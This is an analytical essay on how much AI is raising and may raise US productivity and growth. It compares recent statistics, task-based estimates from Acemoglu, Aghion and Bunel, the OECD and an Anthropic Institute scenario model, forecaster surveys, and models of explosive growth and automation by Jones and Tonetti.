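In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that AI's effect on productivity was finally visible. Fortune (2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The economy had kept growing with fewer workers than expected, which means productivity was higher. According to The Decoder, he put GDP growth in the fourth quarter at 3.7 percent and productivity growth for the year at about 2.7 percent, nearly double the average of the previous decade.

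Later figures were lower. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that the fourth-quarter estimate published that month was 1.4 percent, partly because of a government shutdown. Official data in FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026) show that productivity rose by 2.1 percent in 2025. That is still faster than in the 2010s, but the acceleration is about half the one Brynjolfsson described.

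The Economist estimated AI's contribution from how much people use it. The share of working hours involving generative AI rose 1.6 percentage points, from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in mid-2025. Studies find that AI raises productivity by 15 to 30 percent in real workplaces. Multiplying the increase in use by these gains gives about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth. The magazine thinks this is too high, because it assumes that workers make productive use of all the time they save.

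On the other hand, the calculation counts only additional hours of use, while better AI also makes the existing hours more productive. If the gain on the original 4.1 percent of hours rose from 20 to 40 percent, that alone would add 0.8 percentage points. An estimate based on the systems of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to late 2026.

Philip Luck offers a different explanation in CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. He thinks firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have since let the number fall. Productivity growth rose from 1.3 percent a year in 2013–19 to 2.4 percent in the years since 2022, but output growth barely changed, while growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points. In the internet boom, by contrast, output accelerated from the start.

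Slower growth in hours doesn't explain the productivity gain by itself. With labour's exponent at two thirds, a slowdown of 1.3 points in labour input should reduce output growth by almost 0.9 points, unless something makes up for it. Luck's explanation works only if the missing hours would have produced very little. He has some evidence for this, since the industries that had kept the most surplus workers later slowed the growth of their hours most. None of the six measures of AI exposure he tried predicted which industries slowed their hours most or where productivity accelerated. But the industry productivity data ended in 2024, so his test can't rule out a contribution from AI in 2025 or 2026.

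Luck also cites a measure of TFP from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that corrects for how hard firms work their staff and equipment. It grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, while labour productivity rose by about 2.5 percent.

Other comparisons between industries suggest a slightly larger role for AI. In Kansas City Fed (2026) figures, an industry with 10 points more AI adoption had productivity growth about 2 points faster between late 2023 and mid-2025. Differences in adoption accounted for 19 percent of the variation in growth, but only 3 percent of the variation in how much each industry added to the national acceleration. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that a small set of industries produced most of the gains. In 2025, productivity rose in only half of the 30 service industries covered by the Bureau of Labor Statistics'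 *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026), although it rose 12.9 percent among software publishers.

Syverson (2026) found that productivity growth sped up more in sectors that adopted more AI, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance. It more than doubles when he leaves out retail, where productivity growth sped up with little use of AI. The timing is stronger evidence against AI as the original cause, because productivity growth had already risen from about 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year by mid-2022, before ChatGPT appeared and while investment in AI was still small. AI could have helped sustain the faster pace later.

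Building AI also raises GDP, whether or not anyone uses it productively. Axios reports an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that AI investment contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent GDP growth in early 2026. This spending can raise measured labour productivity, but it doesn't measure what firms gain from AI.

AI most likely added a few tenths of a percentage point to productivity growth in 2025, but other causes probably started the acceleration. AI's effect may be larger in 2026, but the detailed industry data needed to check this are not available yet.

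Brynjolfsson also has a bet with Robert Gordon that productivity will grow by at least 1.8 percent a year through the 2020s. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Gordon pointed out that productivity growth had averaged only 1.1 percent in the 2010s. Growth so far has been fast enough that Brynjolfsson would win even if it fell to about 0.8 percent a year for the rest of the decade. Winning would confirm his forecast of productivity growth but would not show that AI caused the growth.

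### How much warning the signs would give

In Nordhaus's model, economists would almost certainly notice the signs of a growth explosion early. In the path calculated above, capital's share of income rises by 15 percentage points and growth rises from 5 to 8 percent in the first 20 years, more than 30 years before growth reaches 20 percent.

That long warning depends on assuming a constant elasticity and a steady rate of improvement. Change can be much faster in Hanson's model, where machines go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years. Capital's share would then rise during the acceleration, which could be well under way while statisticians were still revising the first figures. Past estimates of the elasticity would give no warning of such a change.

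Extending capital's share in a straight line has the same weakness, because it assumes that future machines will replace labour no faster than past ones did. If capital's share began to rise by 1.5 points a year, it would go from 47 to 80 percent in 22 years instead of 70. Nordhaus's date of 2100 therefore depends on AI not changing the trend, which people who expect an explosion dispute. The choice of a straight line over a curve matters less. In the path above, a forecaster who extended the trend from year 10 would expect the share to reach 80 percent in year 64, and it does so in year 57.

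The signs can also give false alarms. Productivity growth and investment in information technology both surged in the late 1990s, and capital's share rose after 2000, but no explosion followed.

Even an ordinary boom is hard to recognise early. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy is in a period of high productivity growth. At the end of 2025 the probability was 57 percent based on labour productivity, but only 21 percent based on TFP. The Fed's economists also ran the model on data that stopped in 1997, two years into the computer boom. Both probabilities were rising, with labour productivity again ahead of TFP, but neither was conclusive. Forecasters in 1997 had the added difficulty of working with unrevised figures.

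This similarity is only mild evidence that a boom may be starting, because the San Francisco economists compared the present with a period they knew had led to a boom. A fairer test would also count the times when labour productivity pulled ahead of TFP and no boom followed.

Investment could give an earlier signal, since firms have to build data centres before they can earn anything from them. Wachter and Wachter (2026) use technology firms' investment to infer the productivity gains the firms expect. For example, if firms spend $500 billion on equipment that loses 20 percent of its value a year, and they require a 10 percent return, they must expect it to bring in $150 billion a year, or 0.5 percent of output in a $30 trillion economy. The gain to the whole economy could be much smaller if they expect to take that revenue from competitors, or much larger if customers keep most of the benefit.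 The firms may also be wrong about demand.

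## Estimates for the next five to ten years, from Acemoglu's to the scenarios of 2026

Nordhaus looked for signs of explosive growth in national statistics. Most estimates of AI's effect over the next five to ten years instead add up the savings on single tasks, such as answering a customer's question or writing a piece of code. The best known, and one of the lowest, is from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize. In April 2024 he calculated that AI would raise TFP by 0.71 percent. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) points out that this is the total for ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

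### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) used a version of Hulten's theorem (1978) to estimate economy-wide effects from savings on single tasks. Under the theorem, a small percentage cut in costs raises total productivity by that percentage multiplied by the share of spending it affects. Suppose firms spend 2 percent of GDP on bookkeeping, and its cost falls by 10 percent. Firms can then do the same bookkeeping with less labour and equipment, which frees resources worth 0.2 percent of GDP. Those resources can produce something else, so output rises by 0.2 percent.

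The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily bookkeeping can replace other work, matters a great deal for large savings but hardly at all for small ones. In an efficient economy, the last dollar spent on each activity is worth the same, so moving a few dollars between activities gains almost nothing. If a task accounts for 10 percent of spending and its cost falls by 5 percent, output rises by about 0.5 percent whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 2. If the cost falls by 99 percent, output rises by 21 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and to almost eleven times its original level at an elasticity of 2.

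Acemoglu's estimate is the product of four inputs, which Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, set out separately:

TFP gain = share of GDP exposed to AI × share of exposed tasks where AI is profitable × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

= 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0070

The 19.9 percent comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who judged in 2023 which tasks a large language model could make much faster. The 23 percent comes from Svanberg and colleagues, who found that at current costs US firms would profit from using computer vision, software that interprets images, in only that share of the tasks it could do. The saving of 27 percent is the average from two studies, in which AI raised productivity by 14 percent among customer-service staff and by 40 percent among analysts. Acemoglu multiplied by 57 percent because AI saves labour but not offices or equipment.

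Based on the estimates of exposure and profitability, AI would affect only 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks after ten years. Use may already have passed that level, since The Economist estimated that 5.7 percent of working hours involved generative AI in mid-2025. The two measures are not quite the same, because an hour that involves AI can include a lot of unassisted work.

Every input except labour's share depends on the AI of 2023 or earlier. Eloundou and colleagues rated what language models of the GPT-4 generation could do, and the customer-service staff and analysts used the tools of that time. The figure for profitability depends on what computer vision cost then. Acemoglu's result is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the AI of 2023 would add if firms took ten years to adopt it and it never got better or cheaper. It is a poor forecast for 2034 unless further progress in AI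 makes little difference to most work.

Acemoglu lowered the estimate further, to less than 0.55 percent, to account for tasks that are harder for AI to learn. Both studies measured work that AI learns easily because it has a clear standard of success. In other work, the right decision depends on context and nobody can judge the outcome objectively. This argument was stronger when AI could do only short, well-defined tasks.

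### Aghion and Bunel's larger answer

Aghion and Bunel put other numbers into the same formula and got a gain of 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The last column of the table shows the ten-year gain as each input in turn changes from Acemoglu's value to theirs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain after this change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 2.1% |
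| Share of exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 4.6% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 6.8% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 6.8% |

Greater exposure triples the estimate, wider profitability doubles it, and larger savings raise it by half. On a logarithmic scale, exposure accounts for about half of the gap between the two estimates, profitability for about a third and savings for about a sixth.

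The change in profitability is the easiest to defend, because holding the profitable share of tasks at 23 percent assumes that AI will cost as much in ten years as it does today. If computing costs keep falling at their recent rate of 22 percent a year, they will reach 8 percent of their starting level after ten years. Svanberg and colleagues projected that AI would then be profitable in about half of the tasks. If costs halved every year, the share would be about 80 percent.

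The change in exposure matters most but is more doubtful. The 60 percent comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who compared AI with the abilities that jobs require instead of rating individual tasks. They measured a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is close to the share of GDP. A broader measure probably also includes more work that AI helps with only slightly, so the average saving should be smaller, but Aghion and Bunel make it larger.

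Aghion and Bunel raise the estimated saving by adding a trial in which programmers gained 56 percent, which Acemoglu had left out because the assignment was too narrow to represent a job. They also use the customer-service gain after several months, about 25 percent, instead of the 14 percent in the first month. With the lowest and highest values they found for every input, the formula gives anything from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

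Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate from history, without the formula. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8 percent a year before the First World War to 3.1 percent in 1921–32, as factories electrified. In the United States it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent during the computer boom. If AI has a similar effect, it will add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year. This estimate assumes that each technology caused the whole acceleration, although electrification came with other changes in American factories and computers explain only part of the later boom. Aghion and Bunel expect the gain to end once the whole economy has adopted AI, unless AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas.

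### The OECD's version, industry by industry

In *Miracle or Myth?*, the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) adapted Acemoglu's method to individual industries. They replaced his fixed share of profitable tasks with forecasts of how many firms would adopt AI. Official figures at the time put adoption at 5 to 15 percent. They estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over ten years, and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth.

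No single change to Acemoglu's inputs could produce the whole OECD range. With his other inputs unchanged, raising exposure from 20 to 71 percent would give only 0.25 points a year, and the formula would give only 0.35 even if AI could help with every task in the economy. But moderate changes to several inputs together are enough to reach the range. For example, the formula gives 0.27 points with exposure of 40 percent, adoption of 40 percent and a saving of 30 percent.

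The OECD's model also includes two effects that spread between industries. If accountants become more productive and lower their prices, the factories that hire them have lower costs, which adds to the total gain. The other effect, called Baumol's disease after the economist William Baumol, reduces the total gain. Suppose two industries each receive half of all spending, and productivity grows by 4 percent a year in one and not at all in the other. Total productivity grows by 2 percent a year at first. If customers always buy the two products in the same proportions, the improving industry receives only a third of spending once its costs have halved, and total productivity then grows by 1.3 percent a year.

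Baumol's disease would matter most if AI helped only a few industries, such as finance and software, and people did not want much more of what those industries sell. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) found in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* that the effect stays small if buyers switch easily to the cheaper products, or if workers and capital can move freely between industries.

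Adoption and capability matter more. The OECD's *Foundations for Growth and Competitiveness 2026*, as reported by Conversable Economist, estimates that AI would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in seven rich economies if adoption is slow, and up to 1.3 points if AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did and its abilities expand. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, projected gains up to 50 percent smaller in several countries than in the United States and Britain, partly because those countries have fewer of the industries that AI affects most and partly because the economists assumed slower adoption there.

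### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) varies all the main inputs together. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026. Anthropic sells AI models, so it has an interest in how people see their effects, and several inputs come from its own data on how people use Claude. But the paper lists every parameter, and anyone can change the main ones in an online version of the model.

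Without AI, GDP in the model grows by 2 percent a year. AI can take over or assist with cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of workers. Its effect on TFP depends mainly on the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, how much of that work people actually do with AI, and the gain on each piece of work, *a*. This gain is expressed as a logarithm, so a value of 0.45 means that output per worker rises by 57 percent, or that the cost falls by 36 percent.

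Labour receives 60 percent of income, so Hulten's theorem gives

TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × share of tasks affected × share of those done with AI × a

In the substantial scenario for 2030, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3.2 percent. The exact solution is 2.9 percent, because multiplying the terms is accurate only when the savings are small.

Two further parameters determine how AI changes the demand for labour. The automation share is the part of AI's work that it does outright rather than by helping a person. The reinstatement ratio is the amount of new work for people that appears for each unit that machines take over. New tasks roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, but from 1987 to 2017 they replaced about half of the work lost to it.

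| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving on work done with AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI's work that is automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| TFP compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
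| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises by more than TFP because AI makes capital more valuable, so firms buy more of it. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than without AI, which accounts for about 5 points of the 8.3-point rise in GDP. Comparing these GDP figures with Acemoglu's TFP figure therefore exaggerates the disagreement.

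How much capital firms will add is uncertain. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the price of renting it, which makes GDP in the extreme scenario 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. GDP would be 21 percent higher if the capital stock grew by only 1 percent, and 43 percent higher if investors supplied any amount of capital at an unchanged return. Wages depend even more on this assumption, with the average wage in the extreme scenario ranging from 9 percent below its path without AI to 30 percent above it.

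The assumed elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If AI halves the cost of a task relative to other tasks, firms buy 41 percent more of it, so their spending on it falls by 29 percent. The work that people still do then limits how much output can grow. In the model, substitution is also limited within a task, so a contract that AI reviews can't easily replace one that a person reviews.

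The evidence for the value of 0.5 is thin. It goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and other estimates run from below one to above one. The choice of value matters more when AI does more. With an elasticity of 2 instead of 0.5, the paper's TFP formula (leaving out new ideas) gives 0.8 percent instead of 0.7 in the modest scenario, 4.1 instead of 3.0 in the substantial one, and 22 instead of 13 in the extreme one.

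### Why automated research adds so little

AI also speeds up research in the model, but even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI. Korinek and colleagues use the semi-endogenous idea production function, in which ideas get harder to find, at the rate that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the US economy. They assume that research receives a preset share of GDP, about 4 percent by 2030, so AI raises research input only as much as it raises GDP, by 32 percent in the extreme scenario.

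A 32 percent increase in research input can't add much to the stock of ideas in a few years. If the increase were permanent, the stock would eventually be about 10 percent larger, but that would take decades, and most of the extra research comes after 2027. In the year to 2030, the stock grows by 2.02 percent instead of 1.67 percent.

The result depends on tying research to GDP. Korinek and colleagues assume that research needs the same mix of cognitive and physical work as the rest of the economy, so laboratories and experiments slow it down. That is plausible for drug trials, but much less so for research on software or mathematics. If machines did the research themselves and research input grew by 30 percent a year, the same kind of equation would roughly triple productivity growth within five years.

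Better research also never makes AI more capable in the model, because each scenario assumes the path of AI's abilities in advance. The modeller has to include any self-improvement by AI in the assumed gain on each task. Korinek and colleagues say the model therefore can't produce explosive growth, and that its estimate of AI's effect through research is probably a lower bound.

Other omissions could make the output figures too low or too high. The model leaves out rapid progress in robots, which is the main reason the scenarios stop at 2030. It also leaves out financial crises, political reactions, catastrophes, and the possibility that unemployed people spend less and cause further layoffs, which could matter a great deal in a scenario with 12 percent unemployment. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

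### What forecasters expect from capable AI

Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast growth directly. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 specialists in AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with strong track records, and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average. The researchers had contacted 4,866 experts to recruit the 121 in the first three groups, so the experts who took part may not be typical.

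In the survey's slow scenario for 2030, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people in most cognitive and physical work and matches them in cost and reliability. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6 percent probability and the rapid scenario 14 percent. The table shows the median forecasts of average annual GDP growth, overall and in the rapid scenario, with the two groups of AI specialists combined.

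| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The forecasts for the late 2040s are more surprising. In the rapid scenario, AI would have surpassed people at least fifteen years earlier, yet the median economist expects growth of only 3.5 percent a year. In Hanson's model, growth rises to 45 percent when machines can replace workers at a competitive price. The economists cited slow adoption, an ageing population, government policy, infrastructure shortages and the long record of steady growth despite earlier technologies.

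Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of capable AI. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that the main dispute was whether such AI would arrive. Assumptions about these effects can change a growth forecast more than the probability of rapid progress does. Doubling the economists' probability of rapid progress from 14 to 28 percent, while keeping their median forecasts, raises expected growth in the late 2040s by about 0.14 percentage points. Keeping the probability at 14 percent but assuming growth of 15 percent a year after rapid progress raises it by 1.6 points.

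This finding has a weakness, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two people could both choose the slow scenario, even if one expects AI to surpass people in 2035 and the other expects it never will. Their forecasts for the late 2040s would differ widely, and this would be counted as disagreement about AI's economic effects when they actually disagree about the pace of progress. The survey shows that many people expect modest growth even with very capable AI, but its estimate of what divides the experts is less certain.

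People can also hold views about AI that don't match their views about growth. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and asked only about the model's inputs, such as which tasks AI will be able to do and how much time it will save. The median respondent expected AI to handle six of eight listed tasks as well as a professional by 2030, and expected people to use it for 40 percent of the work it could do. About 30 percent expected AI to save no time on tasks suited to it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time at least in half.

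When Korinek and colleagues ran each person's answers through the model, the median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher by 2030 than without AI. That implies average growth of more than 3 percent a year over the second half of the decade, while the public in the survey by Karger and colleagues forecast 2.4 percent. Opinions may have changed in the half year between the surveys, which also reached different people. But many people may not realize how much growth their expectations of AI imply, or may doubt, as the economists do, that savings on individual tasks would add up to that much growth.

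### How much depends on the inputs

Most of the estimates are products of the same few quantities, so they are directly comparable. This table combines exposure and use into one figure, the share of work done with AI.

| Estimate | Share of work done with AI | Cost saving on that work | Total TFP gain | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 27% | 0.7% | 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 4% | 26% | 0.7% | 6 years |
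| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 12% | 36% | 3.1% | 6 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 30% | 40% | 6.8% | 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 30% | 55% | 13.4% | 6 years |

Acemoglu's estimate and the modest scenario have almost the same inputs and the same result, but the modest scenario reaches it in 2030 and Acemoglu's estimate in 2034. The TFP gain is 19 times as large in the highest estimate as in the lowest, mostly because the share of work done with AI is seven times as large. The economic assumptions affect output less. Even in the extreme scenario, moving from the lowest to the highest assumption about the supply of capital only doubles the effect on GDP, and raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 2 increases the TFP gain by about two thirds.

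These exercises are therefore best understood as ways to convert assumptions about AI into estimates of economic output. They are useful for checking whether a person's assumptions are consistent, and Hulten's theorem makes the conversion fairly reliable when the cost savings are small. But the formula takes AI's future capability and its adoption by firms as inputs, and an economist who disagrees with the result can nearly always trace the disagreement to one of them.

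The inputs also include much more than progress in AI, so people who expect equally capable systems can forecast very different growth. Suppose AI can do all cognitive work by 2030, at 55 percent lower cost. In the Anthropic Institute's model, TFP rises by about 2.5 percent if people use AI for a tenth of that work, and by about 17 percent if they use it for six tenths. The economists who expect slow growth after rapid progress in AI may be assuming something like the lower figure for the first few years, but it is harder to justify for the late 2040s.

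The share of work done with AI would also be the earliest way to tell the scenarios apart. Korinek and colleagues put it at 1.4 percent in mid-2026 and assume that it then follows an S-shaped curve. Depending on the scenario, it reaches 2.2, 3.9 or 7.5 percent by the start of 2028, when the effects on GDP are still small. The starting point is disputable. It is only a quarter of The Economist's figure for the share of working hours that involved generative AI a year earlier, partly because Korinek and colleagues give half weight to work in which AI only assists and ignore tasks where people rarely use it. Until economists agree on how to measure the share, they could look at the same offices and disagree about whether the modest or the extreme scenario is coming true.

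## Jones and Tonetti's model of automation and the case for explosive growth

Short-run estimates differ mainly in how much work people will do with AI. Estimates over several decades depend more on what happens once machines can do nearly everything. Some growth models then predict growth of 30 percent a year or more, while others predict less than 3 percent for another fifty years. Much of the difference comes from how the models treat the last few tasks machines learn to do.

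### Why full automation could make growth explode

Extra machines normally bring diminishing returns because there are only so many people to work with them. If machines could do every task, doubling their number would double output, and people could reinvest part of the extra output in still more machines. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show that output would then grow at the rate

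growth of output = g + s × A − δ

Here g is the growth rate of technology, s the share of output that people save, A the output from each unit of capital, and δ the share of capital that wears out each year. If g is 1 percent, s is 20 percent, A is 0.4 and δ is 5 percent, output grows by 4 percent a year. With technology growing at 1 percent a year, A doubles to 0.8 in about 70 years, and output then grows by 12 percent a year. Growth keeps rising without limit, so this is a slow Type I explosion.

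Growth accelerates much faster if machines also do the research. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, consider an economy where output is A × K^β and machines produce both goods and ideas. Output reaches infinity at a definite date if

β + λ / (1 − φ) > 1

where λ and φ are the exponents in the idea production function. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 for the second term from the research on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Doubling research input then eventually improves technology by only 25 percent, but that is enough for an explosion if β is above 0.68. If β is 0.9, for example, doubling the machines and the research eventually multiplies output by 2.3, so each round of investment pays for a proportionally larger one.

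Growth can also explode when machines do only some of the work, if they replace people easily enough. Trammell and Korinek's review includes models where this happens because the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one. At an elasticity of exactly one, Aghion and colleagues find that output reaches infinity if

b / ((1 − a) × (1 − φ)) > 1

where a is the share of production tasks that machines do and b the share of research tasks. If the two shares are equal and φ is −2, machines have to do more than 75 percent of both. If φ is 0.5, a third is enough. (The published proof has a mistake in its last step, which Trammell found and corrected.)

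If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, automating only a fixed share of the work can't make growth explode, because the tasks left to people limit it. Aghion and colleagues think an elasticity below one is the natural case to study. If machines could replace researchers with an elasticity above one, ordinary investment alone would make growth explode, even with no further automation.

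### What could stop an explosion

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth could pass 30 percent a year even without technical progress if an AI system able to replace one worker cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. At a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000.

They estimate that the actual cost is also about $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and a guess that the human brain performs 10^15 calculations a second. If the brain performs ten times as many, which is within the range they consider, the cost is $150,000 and people would have to save all of their income. The calculation also leaves out robots. The argument gets stronger as chip prices fall, but it shows only that explosive growth is possible at plausible costs.

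Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth and think none rules it out. For instance, they think regulation is unlikely to prevent it because AI would be too valuable economically and militarily. Their best precedent is Britain's attempt from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its industrial technology at home. Parliament banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out, and Britain eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that one country can't easily keep a valuable technology from others, but weaker evidence about rules on its use at home, such as a law requiring a doctor to approve every diagnosis. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against putting much confidence in that figure.

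Aghion and colleagues raise objections that would apply even if AI were far more intelligent than people. Good ideas may run out. They suggest that a better researcher, like a better fisherman, "would not change what is in the pond." Physical laws also limit some technologies much more than others. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, but power plants have improved only modestly and are approaching thermodynamic limits. Firms might also stop paying for the human part of research if AI made every innovation obsolete almost at once.

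The Baumol effect may explain why past automation did not make growth explode. As farming became more productive, for example, its share of the economy shrank. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. They eventually do almost everything, yet growth settles at a steady rate and wages still make up about two thirds of all income.

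### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti fitted a model of this kind to American data. Each task in their model follows a simple equation:

output of a task = machine productivity × machines + human productivity × workers

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm uses either a worker or a machine for each task, whichever is cheaper. When it switches from a worker to a machine, the two cost the same, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines improve faster than people.

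Jones and Tonetti therefore divide TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × gap

The baseline is the productivity growth that would occur if machines improved no faster than people. The gap is how many percentage points a year faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP growth was 1.2 percent a year, the baseline was −0.1 percent, capital's share was 0.35 and the gap was 3.6 percentage points. At that gap, a machine that was only as good value as a worker when the firm bought it doubles its productivity relative to the worker in 19 years.

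Jones and Tonetti's baseline implies, surprisingly, that people have barely improved at their own tasks. In standard growth accounting, workers' effective productivity rises by 2.3 percent a year. But automation raises this figure even if nobody gets better at anything, because it concentrates the same workforce on fewer tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, this adds 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percentage points a year, slightly more than the whole increase.

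Jones and Tonetti find this believable because the official TFP figures already remove the effect of more schooling. They suggest that a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays than one in 1950. Their calculation also assumes that, on average, machines first take over tasks where labour costs are high. Under this assumption, the true gap is at least 3.6 points. The assumption fits the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as difficult mathematics, are often easy for machines.

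Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Machines still improve, but only at the third of tasks they already did. Those tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero, whereas it actually rose to 42 percent. Further improvements in machines then make little difference. TFP growth is about 1 percentage point a year lower, which removes 87 percent of its actual growth.

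The 87 percent figure assumes that machines improve at their historical pace in both cases. Engineers who could not automate anything new would surely have worked on something else, so the true loss might have been smaller. The estimates for individual industries are also lower, partly because most of them start in 1987. Freezing automation at the start of the period removes half of later TFP growth in retail and software, and a fifth in computer manufacturing. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, puts automation's contribution to past growth at "around half".

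### The value of infinite productivity

The idea of weak links goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Jones and Tonetti use this idea to calculate how much output would rise if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed.

Let s now be the share of all costs that those tasks account for, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If output today is 1, the production function can be written as

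Y^((σ − 1)/σ) = s + (1 − s)

The first term on the right comes from the tasks that AI will take over, and the second from all the others. Each term is proportional to the output of its tasks raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. When σ is below one, this power is negative, so the first term shrinks to zero as the output of the automated tasks goes to infinity. Only 1 − s is left, and solving for Y gives

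Y = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of the economy. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do, accounts for half of labour income, which is a third of GDP.

| Elasticity between tasks | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% |

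Jones and Tonetti print 18 percent where the formula gives 19. These gains occur only once, but a 19 percent gain spread over ten years would add about 1.8 percentage points a year, nearly doubling US growth for that decade. Conversable Economist reports the same 19 percent from Jones's published essay, but for cognitive labour that makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2.

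The formula leaves out what happens to the people whose tasks AI takes over. If they move to the remaining tasks, output rises further. Erdil and Besiroglu include this effect in a similar calculation, assuming that all the freed resources move without loss. This multiplies output by a further factor of 1/(1 − s), so at an elasticity of 0.3, automating cognitive work raises output by 78 percent instead of 19. The true figure is probably somewhere between, since many programmers would not be good electricians. Jones and Tonetti's longer simulations do let workers move to other tasks, so the omission affects only the quick calculation.

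The elasticity of substitution between tasks matters at least as much. Erdil and Besiroglu find that automating 90 percent of tasks would raise output 100-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, but their formula gives only 27-fold at 0.3. They doubt that the elasticity is below about a third, because most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are higher. Jones and Tonetti respond to this kind of argument by saying that those estimates can only be an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. When labour becomes expensive, firms also move whole tasks from people to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

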